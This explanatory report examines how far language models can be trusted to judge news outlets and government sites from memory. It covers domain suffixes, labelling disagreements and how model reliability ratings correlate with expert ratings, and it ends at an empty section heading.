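# Judging Sources from Memory: When a Language Model's Own Knowledge of News Outlets and Government Portals Can Be Trusted

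## What it means to judge a source from memory

Judging a source from memory means using a website's name or address, and what one already knows, to decide what kind of organisation runs it and how far to trust it. People do this whenever they scan search results. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also do it when they work as agents, running searches and reading the results until they have enough to write an answer. A typical search returns about ten results, each with a title, an address and some text, and the model has to choose which pages to open, believe and cite.

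*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (Sharma and Suchdev, 2026) describes two agents in this position. In October 2026, Sharma and Suchdev asked one agent built on an OpenAI model and another on an Anthropic model to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, with cited sources. Each agent wrote 18 reports. The OpenAI agent opened documents and searched inside them. It cited an average of seven sources per report, and 94% of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. The Anthropic agent had a tool for opening pages but never used it. It wrote all 18 reports from search results, citing an average of 35 sources per report and 391 different pages in total.

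In one run the Anthropic agent searched for the companies' credit ratings, cited a page that reported Microsoft's top rating, and based its verdict on it. It matters a good deal whether such a page belongs to a rating agency, a newspaper or an anonymous stock blog. The agent had to work that out from the list of results or leave the question open. Sharma and Suchdev's records show how much an agent may cite without a closer look, but not why this agent picked one source over another, because they were studying how agents interpret a user's priorities.

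Even without opening a page, a model may have more than the source's name to go on. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, each search result includes the page's address, title, date of last update and encrypted content, which the system decrypts for the model. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how agents assign citations, the search tool returned up to 10,000 characters of text per result, or well over a thousand words.

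Still, none of Anthropic's four fields is a third party's description of the publisher. The page text may describe the publisher, but the publisher usually wrote that description itself, and a bad medical site can call itself a trusted authority as easily as a good one can. To get an outside opinion, the agent has to search again or rely on what it learned in training.

Some evidence suggests that a site's name affects whether a model chooses it as a source. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected real conversations from 613 users of four chatbots. Claude cited about 20% of the pages its searches returned, ChatGPT 13% and Grok under 2%, and the cited pages came from more popular sites than the results as a whole. Popular sites may have better pages, so this alone proves little about the effect of names. Song, Park and colleagues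 (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, found stronger evidence in experiments where agents chose the same item more often when it carried a favoured site's name.

Developers also rely on this kind of judgement. Anthropic's 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that the company's early agents kept choosing content farms (sites that produce pages to rank well in search engines) over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. Such advice can only work if the model can tell a content farm from an authoritative source.

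### Memory, recognition and guessing

Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates two kinds of knowledge. **Parametric knowledge**, or memory, is what a model acquires in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Contextual knowledge is what the model finds in the text it is given, such as a search result. A model may still rely on memory even when it is given a long excerpt. Augenstein cites studies in which models ignored the text because it conflicted with what they had learned, although in her group's work on checking claims, models relied on the text more often than on memory.

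A model's memory ends at its **knowledge cut-off**, the date after which nothing is in its training data. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists the cut-off among the basic limits of a model without search. If a newspaper changed owners after the cut-off, the model's memory still contains the old owner.

To use what it remembers about an organisation, the model has to connect the organisation with a web address. In www.reuters.com/world, the owner registers reuters.com, which is the domain name. Song and colleagues treat everything under one domain name as one source. Anyone can register a name with the suffix .com or .org, but the United States reserves .gov for its public bodies. Two names that differ only in the suffix may have unrelated owners. For example, the American Lyme Disease Foundation owns aldf.com, and the Animal Legal Defense Fund owns aldf.org.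 When Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models to rate aldf.com, five mistook it for the animal group's site.

**Recognition** means that the model links a name or address to the right real organisation. It is hard to detect from outside, because a model can base a fluent answer on the words in the name. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) tested for recognition by asking 36 models an open question about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. An answer earned credit only if it gave a specific fact that was true of that entity alone and that nobody could work out from the question. Refusals, vague answers and biographies of the wrong person scored zero.

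As a control, Li and Shi added invented entities. Models received credit for invented people and tools at most 2% of the time. The rate reached 6% for invented research papers, because a descriptive title lets a model guess at the contents.

Domain names are often descriptive in the same way. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives two examples from Llama 3.3, a model made by Meta. For witneygazette.com, the model assumed from the name that this was a local news site for Witney in Oxfordshire and rated its credibility as medium. The rating service Media Bias/Fact Check rated it high, and the study attributes the error to that mistaken assumption. For gooddaytemple.com, the model answered "low", which matched the service's rating. But its reasons were that it had no information about the site and that the name seemed vague,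 so the correct label isn't evidence that the model had any knowledge of the site.

The model should have abstained there. **Abstention** means that the model states that it does not know the source and gives no label. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, accepts phrases such as "I don't know" and "I am not sure". Yang and Menczer gave their models a rating of −1 to use for abstaining. A model that says it does not know the source but still gives a label has not abstained, because a program that reads only the label will use it like any other.

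Models also seem to distinguish internally between recognising and guessing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside models that track whether a model recognises the entity it is reading about. They think this recognition plays a key part in whether the model makes things up.

A **hallucinated source characterisation** is a description of a website that a model states as fact but neither learned nor read, and that is false or unsupported. One example is the animal group's name attached to aldf.com. An outdated label is a different fault, because the model learned it and it was once right. Rating a real, correctly identified newspaper higher than experts do is not a hallucination either.

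The alternative to judging a source from memory is a **lookup**, which means checking the source against a maintained list, an official registry or a database of ratings. Some lookups happen before a source reaches the model. For example, Anthropic lets developers give its search tool a list of domains to allow or block, so whoever wrote the list judges the sources. A lookup takes time and often money, and it only helps with sites that somebody has entered.

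### Four questions about one search result

"Is this a good source?" can mean any of four things:

- What type of body publishes the site: a newspaper, a ministry, a university, a shop?
- What reputation does that body have among people who assess such things?
- Is this particular page accurate?
- Does the page really come from that body?

Models tend to answer the first two questions together and leave the others unanswered. Yang and Menczer gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only the address reuters.com. It returned the top score of 1.0 and called Reuters "a well-established international news organization known for its accurate and unbiased reporting". That answer covers type and reputation, but it could not cover any particular page because the question didn't include one.

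The answers can differ for the same page. Suppose an agent searches for a budget figure and finds a Seattle Times opinion column that gets it wrong. The publisher is a newspaper with an excellent reputation, and the page does come from the paper. Microsoft notes in its guidance for teachers that the rating company NewsGuard gives the Seattle Times 100%, but adds that such ratings cover entire sites, not single articles.

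Suppose a stranger copies a correct Seattle Times article onto a lookalike domain, one made to pass for the paper's own. The copy is accurate and the paper is still reputable, but the page isn't the paper's. An agent that remembers only that the Seattle Times is reliable will treat the two pages alike, and will keep trusting the copy even after the stranger changes a figure in it.

A model can answer some of these questions from memory much better than others. A publisher's type and reputation may have appeared many times in the training data. A page published last week was not in any model's training data, so the publisher's reputation can only make the page's accuracy more or less likely. Identifying where the page comes from requires checking every letter of the address in the result.

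### Expert ratings and how to compare them with a model's

A source's type can usually be checked against a registry or the organisation's own legal status. Reputation requires human judgment, and a few organisations assess it professionally for news sites. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes how the company's journalists and editors judge each site on nine weighted criteria of credibility and transparency, which add up to a score between 0 and 100. The criteria include whether the site corrects its errors, separates news from opinion, avoids deceptive headlines and discloses its owners. The score therefore measures how an outlet works, which is evidence about whether its articles are true, but not proof.

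Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is the other rating service that often comes up in this research. Yang and Menczer used a combined list instead of either service alone. Other researchers had compiled the list from six sets of ratings, which agreed well with one another, and Yang and Menczer kept the 7,523 websites that also appeared in a ranking of active, popular sites.

An expert rating of this kind is a reference point that can be disputed. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images treat news brands, uses MBFC as its standard but describes it as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats agreement with MBFC as agreement with one professional standard, which seems the right way to read all such figures.

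Researchers usually report the agreement as a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two raters order the same items. The common version is Spearman's rho. In this example with five invented outlets, the experts score out of 100, the models score between 0 and 1, and each rater's ranking is in brackets.

| Outlet | Experts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 (1) | 0.90 (2) | 0.70 (3) |
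| B | 80 (2) | 0.95 (1) | 0.80 (2) |
| C | 60 (3) | 0.60 (3) | 0.90 (1) |
| D | 40 (4) | 0.30 (5) | 0.20 (5) |
| E | 10 (5) | 0.55 (4) | 0.40 (4) |

For each outlet, take the difference *d* between the experts' rank and the model's rank, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* outlets and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

Model 1 swaps A with B and D with E. Its squared rank differences add up to 4, so rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Model 2 also swaps D with E, but it swaps the experts' first and third choices as well. Its squared differences add up to 10, so rho is 0.5. Yang and Menczer found similar values. The nine models correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, and with the experts at 0.50.

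Model 2 is the worse guide for ranking outlets, but the better one if the agent only needs to know whether an outlet is in the upper or lower half of the scale. It gets all five right, while Model 1 puts E, the experts' worst outlet, in the upper half. Yang and Menczer avoided pass-or-fail measures like this because somebody has to choose the dividing line, and they had no good reason to prefer one line over another. A developer building an agent often does have a reason, and then rho is only part of what they need to know.

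Rho compares only the order of the ratings, so a model that scores every outlet far too high can still have a perfect rho. The calculation also excludes sources that a model declines to rate. Yang and Menczer's main figures rest on the 3,077 websites that all nine models rated, about 41% of the list.

### The argument for relying on memory

Agents rely on remembered labels all the time, and developers let them, mostly without explaining why this should be safe. The argument below is a reconstruction, not taken from any one author, of what someone would have to believe for the practice to make sense. It concerns a single label, such as "national newspaper" or "highly reliable", on a single search result.

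1. **The label is agreed.** Qualified judges who examined the source would give it the same label.
2. **The model knows it.** The model recognises the source and learned this label, as opposed to guessing from the name.
3. **It is still true.** Nothing has happened since the knowledge cut-off to change it.
4. **The identity is right.** The page comes from the body that the model has in mind.
5. **Errors are cheaper than checking.** The mistakes that remain cost less than a lookup would.

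If all five hold, the agent may use the label without a lookup. Even a good label covers only the source's type and reputation, so the page itself may still be inaccurate.

The premises fail for different reasons, and different people would have to fix them. The first depends on whether expert judges agree about an outlet. If they disagree, a bigger model won't help, because there is no settled answer for it to learn. If they agree because they share a blind spot, the premise holds, but the label may still mislead. The second premise concerns the model, the third concerns the world since the model's training ended, and the fourth concerns the address the agent is looking at. The fifth depends on what the user wants the answer for, since the same label can be good enough for sorting a reading list and too weak for a medical claim.

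Small doubts about each premise also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four premises holds for 95% of an agent's search results, and that failures are independent. All four then hold for about 81% of results (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because an obscure site is both harder for the model to recognise and less likely to have an agreed rating. Failures are therefore probably concentrated among obscure sites and fairly rare among well-known ones. A failed premise also doesn't always produce a wrong label, as gooddaytemple.com shows.

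The agent can check very little of this from memory. It may have some sense of whether it recognises a name, but it cannot remember changes made after its training, and a lookalike address deceives by bringing the genuine organisation to mind.

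## Source type: news outlets, government portals and other sites

A source's type looks like the safest detail for an agent to rely on from memory, because whether a site belongs to a newspaper, a ministry or a shop seems to be a plain fact.

For most sites, type is probably easier to judge than reputation, but the model still has to know which body runs the site and then decide which category that body belongs to. The Bank of England's address, bankofengland.co.uk, has the suffix that British companies use, so a model that had never heard of the Bank might take it for a commercial lender. Even a model that knows the state has owned the Bank since 1946 has to decide whether a central bank counts as "government". That depends on how the category is defined, so knowing more about the Bank won't help.

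For some addresses, though, a simple rule does most of the work.

### What the suffix settles

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the registry for .gov, the suffix reserved for American public bodies, from federal departments to cities, tribes and school districts. It publishes a list of registered names, with the organisation behind each one and its level of government. An agent can therefore tell from a .gov address that a US public body holds it, even if the site belongs to a village that never appeared in the training data. The agent can look up which body it is in CISA's list.

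Judging a site by its .gov address is also a guess from the name, like the one that misled a model about witneygazette.com. This guess is sound, though, because the registry must approve every .gov address, while anyone can put "gazette" in a web address.

Other countries have similar arrangements, with different spellings and different gaps.

| Country | Government suffix | Public bodies with other addresses |
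|---|---|---|
| United States | .gov, .mil | usps.com (the Postal Service) |
| United Kingdom | .gov.uk | parliament.uk, nhs.uk (the health service), bankofengland.co.uk |
| Canada | gc.ca, canada.ca | ontario.ca (a provincial government), bankofcanada.ca |
| France | .gouv.fr | elysee.fr (the presidency), banque-france.fr |
| Mexico | .gob.mx | ine.mx (the electoral authority), banxico.org.mx (the central bank) |
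| Brazil | .gov.br | stf.jus.br (the supreme court), camara.leg.br (the lower house) |
| Japan | .go.jp | boj.or.jp (the central bank) |
| Germany | none in general use | bundesregierung.de (the federal government), bundesbank.de |

The British government publishes a list of .gov.uk domain names, much as CISA does for .gov. The Dutch central government keeps a public register of its websites, most of which have ordinary .nl addresses, so people can check whether a site is official even without a special suffix.

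Anyone who writes a rule to identify government sites by suffix has to know each country's conventions. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) covers news about nine countries. Brazil and Colombia use a form of "gov", Haiti uses "gouv", and the other six use "gob", so a program that looks only for "gov" would miss most of these governments. Even a complete list of suffixes would miss Chile's health ministry, at minsal.cl. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses address patterns as part of its method for sorting the sites that chatbots cited, and its examples for government include .gov.ca. That pattern doesn't match canada.ca or gc.ca, where Canada's federal government publishes most of its material. A good language model is likely to know such conventions for dozens of countries,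 so its memory may be more useful here than a short list of patterns.

A suffix rule must also check only the end of the site's name, because the owner of example.com can easily create irs.gov.example.com, and fake portals exploit this. Programs often use the Public Suffix List, which Mozilla maintains, to find the registered part of an address. With the list, a program can recognize manchester.gov.uk as a registered name of its own, so it doesn't merge every council in Britain into one source.

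Other suffixes are less informative than they appear. The .edu registry now accepts only accredited American colleges and universities, but earlier holders kept their names, including academia.edu, a for-profit company where researchers share papers, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The .int suffix is stricter because it requires a treaty between governments. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses it at who.int. Country suffixes give a site no official status, and companies around the world use Colombia's .co as a short alternative to .com. Kerche and colleagues used country suffixes as a first clue to a site's country, then classified the 500 most important news sites by hand.

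A reserved suffix such as .gov is very good evidence that a site is official, but its absence is only weak evidence that the site is not, because many American towns and counties still publish under .com, .org or .us. To recognize those sites as official, the model has to know the government body itself.

### Public bodies and state media on ordinary addresses

Central banks show how arbitrary a domain suffix can be. The Reserve Bank of Australia and the Bank of England are both publicly owned, but the first uses rba.gov.au and the second a .co.uk address. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's board uses federalreserve.gov, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis uses stlouisfed.org. An agent that searches for American unemployment figures may well land on the St. Louis bank's statistics pages. If it relies on the suffix, it will treat two parts of one central banking system as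 different types of source. The regional banks are hard even for an expert to classify, because Congress created them but private banks hold their stock.

News organisations that receive state money are harder to judge. The BBC gets most of its money from a licence fee and operates under a royal charter. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, receives federal tax money. Russia's government funds RT, and Xinhua is the Chinese state's own news agency. All four use ordinary web addresses and publish news every day. A model can learn who owns and funds each of them as facts, but most readers care about how far the state controls what they publish, which is a matter of judgement.

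Definitions of "news" differ on this. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) defines it as original reporting, current news and opinion, which would include all four. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) requires factual reporting "under professional journalistic standards". Under that definition, one has to judge how good Xinhua's journalism is before deciding whether it is a news outlet, so the label is no longer a plain fact about the publisher. An agent would do better to keep two labels, one for what the site publishes and one for who owns or funds it. For example, "news agency, state-owned" is short, checkable and more informative than either "news" or "government".

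Party websites raise a similar problem. A governing party isn't the government, so conservatives.com wasn't an official British government site even when the Conservatives were in office. Kerche and colleagues use a category called "Government & Politics", which covers government services, political institutions and political commentary. A ministry, the party that runs it and a blogger who attacks both could all receive the same label. This did little harm in their study, because they only needed to separate news sites from everything else. It could do much more harm in an agent that gives extra weight to official sources, because the party and the blogger could receive that weight too.

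Intergovernmental bodies also fall between categories. Governments create and fund the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics, but neither is a government. Both use .org, as charities and campaign groups do. DeVerna and colleagues classify un.org and oecd.org as research, alongside think tanks, while Shi and colleagues classify who.int and the European Union's europa.eu as "government/institutional". Either choice is defensible, so even a model that has learned a lot about the OECD could choose a different category from the one in the dataset.

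### How often models and people give the same label

Few studies have directly tested whether models can identify a site's type from memory. Most researchers who had a model label websites wanted the labels for some other purpose, and they often gave the model more than the address.

Shi and colleagues provide the most detailed check. To study what kinds of sites ChatGPT and Google send American desktop users to, they classified the 4,266 domains that received the most visits from chatbots and search engines. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assigned each domain a type using definitions and examples of twelve categories. It could search the web when it didn't recognise a site, so the results reflect its memory supplemented by searches, which is close to how a careful agent might work.

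One of the authors then labelled 100 of the domains without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on 79. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. If the coder calls 25% of sites "games" and the model calls 17% "games", both will choose "games" for the same site by luck about 4% of the time (0.25 × 0.17). Adding up the same product for every category gives a chance agreement of 12%. Kappa is then (0.79 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no better than luck.

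Precision and recall differ a great deal between categories. In the table below, precision is the share of the model's labels that the coder also assigned, and recall is the share of the coder's labels that the model also assigned. The counts of shared labels follow from those two figures.

| Category | Coder's count | Model's count | Shared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News/journalism | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
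| Government/institutional | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Academic research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reference/knowledge | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Tools and web software | 17 | 13 | 12 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Games and guides | 25 | 17 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Manufacturers and brands | 13 | 14 | 13 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Other | 6 | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o found every site that the coder called news, but it also labelled four other sites as news. An agent with the same habit would miss few news sites but would mistake a fair number of other sites for news. With only nine sites labelled news, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 81%. The government figures rest on three or four sites, so they show little except that nothing went badly wrong.

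Agreement was only slightly lower for less popular sites, at 77% for domains ranked below 1,000 compared with 80% for the 200 most visited. A larger drop might be expected if the main problem were a failure to recognise sites. Weighting each site by its traffic gives 79%, and counting all 4,266 equally gives 77%. However, even the lowest-ranked sites on this list are fairly prominent, and the model could search, so these figures don't show what would happen with obscure sites and no search.

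GPT-4o also gave each answer a confidence score. Its content label matched the coder's 84% of the time when the score was at least 0.90, and 62% of the time when it was lower. Shi and colleagues sensibly use the score to rank labels by reliability and don't treat it as a probability. They based their main content analysis on the 3,245 domains that scored at least 0.90.

Before the analysis, the researchers also replaced the model's answers for two suffixes. They labeled every .edu domain academic research, so academia.edu would get the same label as a university. They labeled every .gov domain "reference/knowledge", so anyone using the government category to count official sources would miss every American agency with a .gov site. The validation figures are for the model's original answers.

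Kerche and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read the first 3,000 characters of each site's landing page and choose one of eight categories. They told it to ignore the domain name. Its choices matched categories adapted from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that sells website classifications, for 89% of 250 domains. Labelling every domain through Cloudflare would have cost over $5,000.

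The 89% is higher than GPT-4o's 79%, but the two numbers aren't comparable. Kerche and colleagues used fewer, broader categories and compared the model with a commercial database instead of a person. More importantly, they had the model classify sites by reading landing pages, not from memory. Reading also has a weakness, because the publisher writes the landing page. A private company that helps people fill in visa forms can make its page resemble a government portal, and a model that follows the instruction to ignore the address can't use the best clue that it isn't one.

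*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates how chatbots answer real users' questions, used labels that came strictly from a model's memory. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, received only a web address and assigned it one of ten types. The only worked example in its instructions was usa.gov, one of the easiest government sites to classify. The researchers checked 50 domains by hand, but their description of the check gives no agreement figure. Even if all 50 labels had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as about 6%.

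Errors in classifying source type affected the rest of the study, because Ceron and colleagues scored credibility only for sites in five types they considered informational, including news, scientific and governmental sites. They excluded non-profit organisations and commercial sites. If the model mistook a public health agency for a charity, the results did not include that agency's credibility.

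Some researchers write rules to label sources instead of asking a model for each label. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 15,942 citations from three chatbots and search products that answered mental health questions, and used rules to sort the 1,713 cited domains into nine types. Two authors reviewed all of the 100 most-cited domains, and two people independently labelled a random sample of 200 from the rest. Kappa was 0.88 between the two people, and 0.89 and 0.86 between each of them and the rules, so the rules agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

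That result is good, but the rules still depend on knowledge that a domain suffix doesn't provide, such as the fact that the Mayo Clinic is a non-profit and WebMD a business. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, helped draft the classifier, so the rules are partly a model's memory that people have checked. They also give the same address the same label every time. For a limited subject such as mental health, where ten domains made up 44% of the English citations, an agent's developer could draft and check similar rules in an afternoon.

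Ready-made lists can be used to identify news outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) checked 83,533 domains cited by AI search systems against a compiled list of news outlets and found 1,795 of them on it. DeVerna and colleagues used a similar list of over 23,000 domains. Using a list avoids invented newspapers, but any outlet missing from it is silently classified as something else, and small local papers are probably the most likely to be missing. Such lists can also include sites that aren't news outlets, because the rating services whose databases feed them assess other kinds of site too. For example, the ratings list that Yang and Menczer used included aldf.com, the site of a Lyme disease foundation.

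### Why careful labellers disagree

A 79% agreement rate might mean that the model gets a fifth of sites wrong, or that many sites have no single right answer. Shi and colleagues had only one human coder, so their figures can't show which is true.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared the sources of Wikipedia with those of Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. They had Google's Gemini Flash 3.6 sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. As a check, Claude Opus 5 labelled 400 of the same citations and agreed with Gemini on 82%. Two people then labelled 150 citations on which the models agreed and 50 on which they disagreed.

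The people agreed with each other 90% of the time when the models agreed, but only 30% of the time when the models disagreed.

If the 200 citations that people saw are typical of the full set of 400, two people would agree on roughly 79% of the full set (0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.30). GPT-4o agreed with its human coder at the same rate on a different task. Among the citations on which two people agree, Gemini would give the same answer about 94% of the time. Most of the disagreement seems to come from categories that don't fit the material, and a small part from the model's own mistakes. Gemini worked from the full citation, not from memory, so the 94% is more of an upper limit for an agent that has only an address.

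The first premise of the argument for relying on memory is that qualified judges would agree on a site's label. With eight to twelve general-purpose categories, they would disagree on perhaps one site in five.

The table shows how this happens with three sites. It adds the scheme from *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether chatbots cite suitable sources. That scheme has a broad "official" type for governments, regulators and non-profits. An asterisk marks entries that follow from a study's definitions or rules rather than from an example it names.

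| Site | Shi and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | DeVerna and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO (who.int) | Government/institutional | Government | Research* | Official* |
| Mayo Clinic (mayoclinic.org) | Reference/knowledge | Non-profit health system | No pattern fits* | Official* |
| PubMed (on nih.gov) | Reference/knowledge* | Academic | Government* | Research* |

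Everyone in this table knows what the WHO is, but one scheme classifies it by who set it up, and another groups it with bodies that produce similar reports. Shi and colleagues classify the Mayo Clinic by what its site offers, which is articles about diseases, while Nguyen and colleagues classify it by the publisher's legal form and business.

PubMed, a database of medical research, is hard to classify because the US National Institutes of Health runs it but university researchers wrote most of what it contains. Its domain suffix suggests a government source, but its authorship suggests an academic one. Mehdizadeh and colleagues encountered such conflicts so often that they made two rules for them. The first is that the type of the specific work overrides the type of the site, so an opinion column on nytimes.com counts as opinion and a CNN report on YouTube counts as news. The second is that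 when a citation identifies a book but links to a scanned copy in an online archive, the book determines the type.

Those rules matter for agents because a remembered label applies to a whole site rather than to an individual work. Knowing that YouTube is social media barely helps an agent decide whether a particular video comes from a broadcaster or a teenager. The rest of the address sometimes helps. Of 584 citations whose addresses pointed to an opinion section of one of six large American and British news sites, Gemini labelled 89% as opinion or advocacy. An agent can make that judgment from the full address without opening the page.

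Much of this disagreement can be avoided by asking narrower questions. "Does a government control the publisher?" has a definite answer for most sites, while "What type of source is this?" leaves the model to choose its own definition. The WHO might require an even narrower question, such as whether the publisher's members are states. With narrow questions, the main source of error is the model's knowledge, which a developer can test against a registry.

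### Official status and accuracy

Even when the model correctly identifies a site as a government site, the page may be inaccurate. Mehdizadeh and colleagues warn against treating their own categories as measures of reliability or accuracy, because the categories describe only types of source.

There is still a reasonable case for giving official sources extra weight. On some questions, the official body determines the answer. If a tax office sets the filing deadline at 31 January, its website is the best place to check, and a newspaper that prints another date is wrong. The same goes for the text of a law, a certified election result or the list of approved medicines. Official sites also have identifiable owners, who usually face some consequence for publishing nonsense.

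Experts seem to share this view, at least for important decisions. Seo and colleagues scored each type of source from 1 to 5 on how well it suits each subject. In medicine, law and finance, only official and research sources received a 5, while blogs and forums received a 1 in medicine and law. One hundred specialists, ten per subject, independently rated the same combinations, and their average always differed from the researchers' score by less than two points. For programming questions, however, forums such as Stack Overflow also received a 5.

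But the specialists rated types of source rather than individual pages. They agreed that an official body is a suitable place to look for medical information, but nobody asked them whether any given official page was correct. Their "official" category also included non-profits, so the rating doesn't apply to governments alone.

Governments also have interests. A ministry reporting on the success of its own policy is much like a company reviewing its own product. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the quality of its official inflation and growth figures. An agent that trusted the national statistics office because it was official would have repeated the disputed figures. An agent can't use the suffix to tell an independent statistics office from one under political pressure, since both have the same kind of address.

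An official site may also host claims that no official has checked. On regulations.gov, US agencies post public comments on proposed rules. VAERS, the American database of health problems after vaccination, accepts reports from anyone, and a report there doesn't establish that the vaccine caused the problem. Members of Congress publish press releases on house.gov, including ones that attack other members. A model would be right to label all these sites "government". Official pages can also change when a new administration takes over.

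The weight the label deserves therefore depends on the claim. An official page is close to conclusive evidence of what a government has decided or what its position is. But the government is an interested party on whether its policy worked, so the agent should look for a source outside the government. This distinction matters because models tend to favour government sources.

An answer can be wrong even when it cites a well-chosen official source. In Seo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, drew 42% of its citations from official sources and only 8% from types unsuitable for the subject. Yet 42% of its citations were to pages that gave little or no support for the sentence citing them.

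## Reputation: how far models agree with experts and with each other

People disagree more about a site's reliability than about its type. It therefore makes sense to check whether professional raters agree on an outlet's reputation before asking whether a model knows it.

### How closely the experts agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 web domains. Two of the sets came from NewsGuard and MBFC. A third came from Ad Fontes Media, an American company whose analysts score individual articles in groups of at least three that include left, right and centre views. The fourth came from eight professional fact-checkers, who had rated how much they trusted each of 60 sites for an earlier experiment. The other two were compilations, including the Iffy index, which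 lists 1,388 unreliable sites.

Where two sets covered the same sites, the rank correlation between them ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites. That seems fair, although the six sets aren't all independent. The Iffy index takes its entries from the sites that MBFC rates lowest, so some of the agreement between those two comes from shared ratings.

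No rater had covered every site, so the researchers used a program to predict the missing scores from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that captures the most variation across many sets of scores. Their scale captured 68% of the variation. That figure may be slightly too high, because they produced several versions of the filled-in data and kept the one in which the raters agreed most.

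The combined scale runs from 0 for Natural News, a site known for false health claims, to 1 for Reuters. The table gives the combined score for seven outlets and some of the original ratings, converted to the same range. A dash means there is no published rating.

| Outlet | Combined | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Tribune | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
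| New York Times | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| HuffPost | 0.72 | – | 0.83 | – | 0.52 |
| Common Dreams | 0.54 | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All four raters put the New York Times near the top, and three of the four put Before It's News at the bottom. They disagree much more about Common Dreams, a progressive American site, which gets 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. There is therefore no single expert view of Common Dreams for a model to learn.

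The scores for Fox News are close together, but the verdicts still differ. NewsGuard used to advise that sites scoring below 60 out of 100 generally fail basic standards, and many researchers have adopted that cutoff. If it applied to every column, Fox News would pass with Ad Fontes and fail with the other three. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the combined scale at 0.7, which makes HuffPost reliable but not MSNBC, at 0.59. For outlets near the cutoff, an agent that needs a yes-or-no answer will meet more expert disagreement than one that can use a score.

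Combining raters cancels out their individual quirks but, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't remove a bias they all share.

### How nine models rated the same sites

Yang and Menczer used this combined scale as their expert standard. They gave nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the domain names of the 7,523 sites. The models couldn't search or read the sites, so every rating came from memory or guessing.

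The averages, 0.79 between models and 0.50 with the experts, are fairly typical of the individual results. Agreement with the experts ranged from 0.45, for OpenAI's o1-mini and the smallest Llama model, to 0.55, for GPT-4o. Agreement between two models ranged from 0.60 to 0.90, so even the least similar pair agreed more with each other than any model did with the experts. Which company made the model hardly mattered. For example, GPT-4 correlated at 0.90 with GPT-4o and at 0.87 with Meta's largest Llama.

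Larger models weren't consistently more accurate, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, the average of the nine models. Among the sites they rated, the models were also no more accurate on popular sites than on obscure ones.

A correlation of 0.50 is within the range of the experts' own correlations, which run from 0.32 to 0.90. Hernandes and Corsi (2024) point out in *LLMs Left, right, and center* that a similar figure from an earlier test falls in the middle of that range. But the comparison favors the models, because they were compared with a combined score. Combining the ratings removes most individual quirks, so the result should be easier to match than any single rater's scores.

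### What the gap shows

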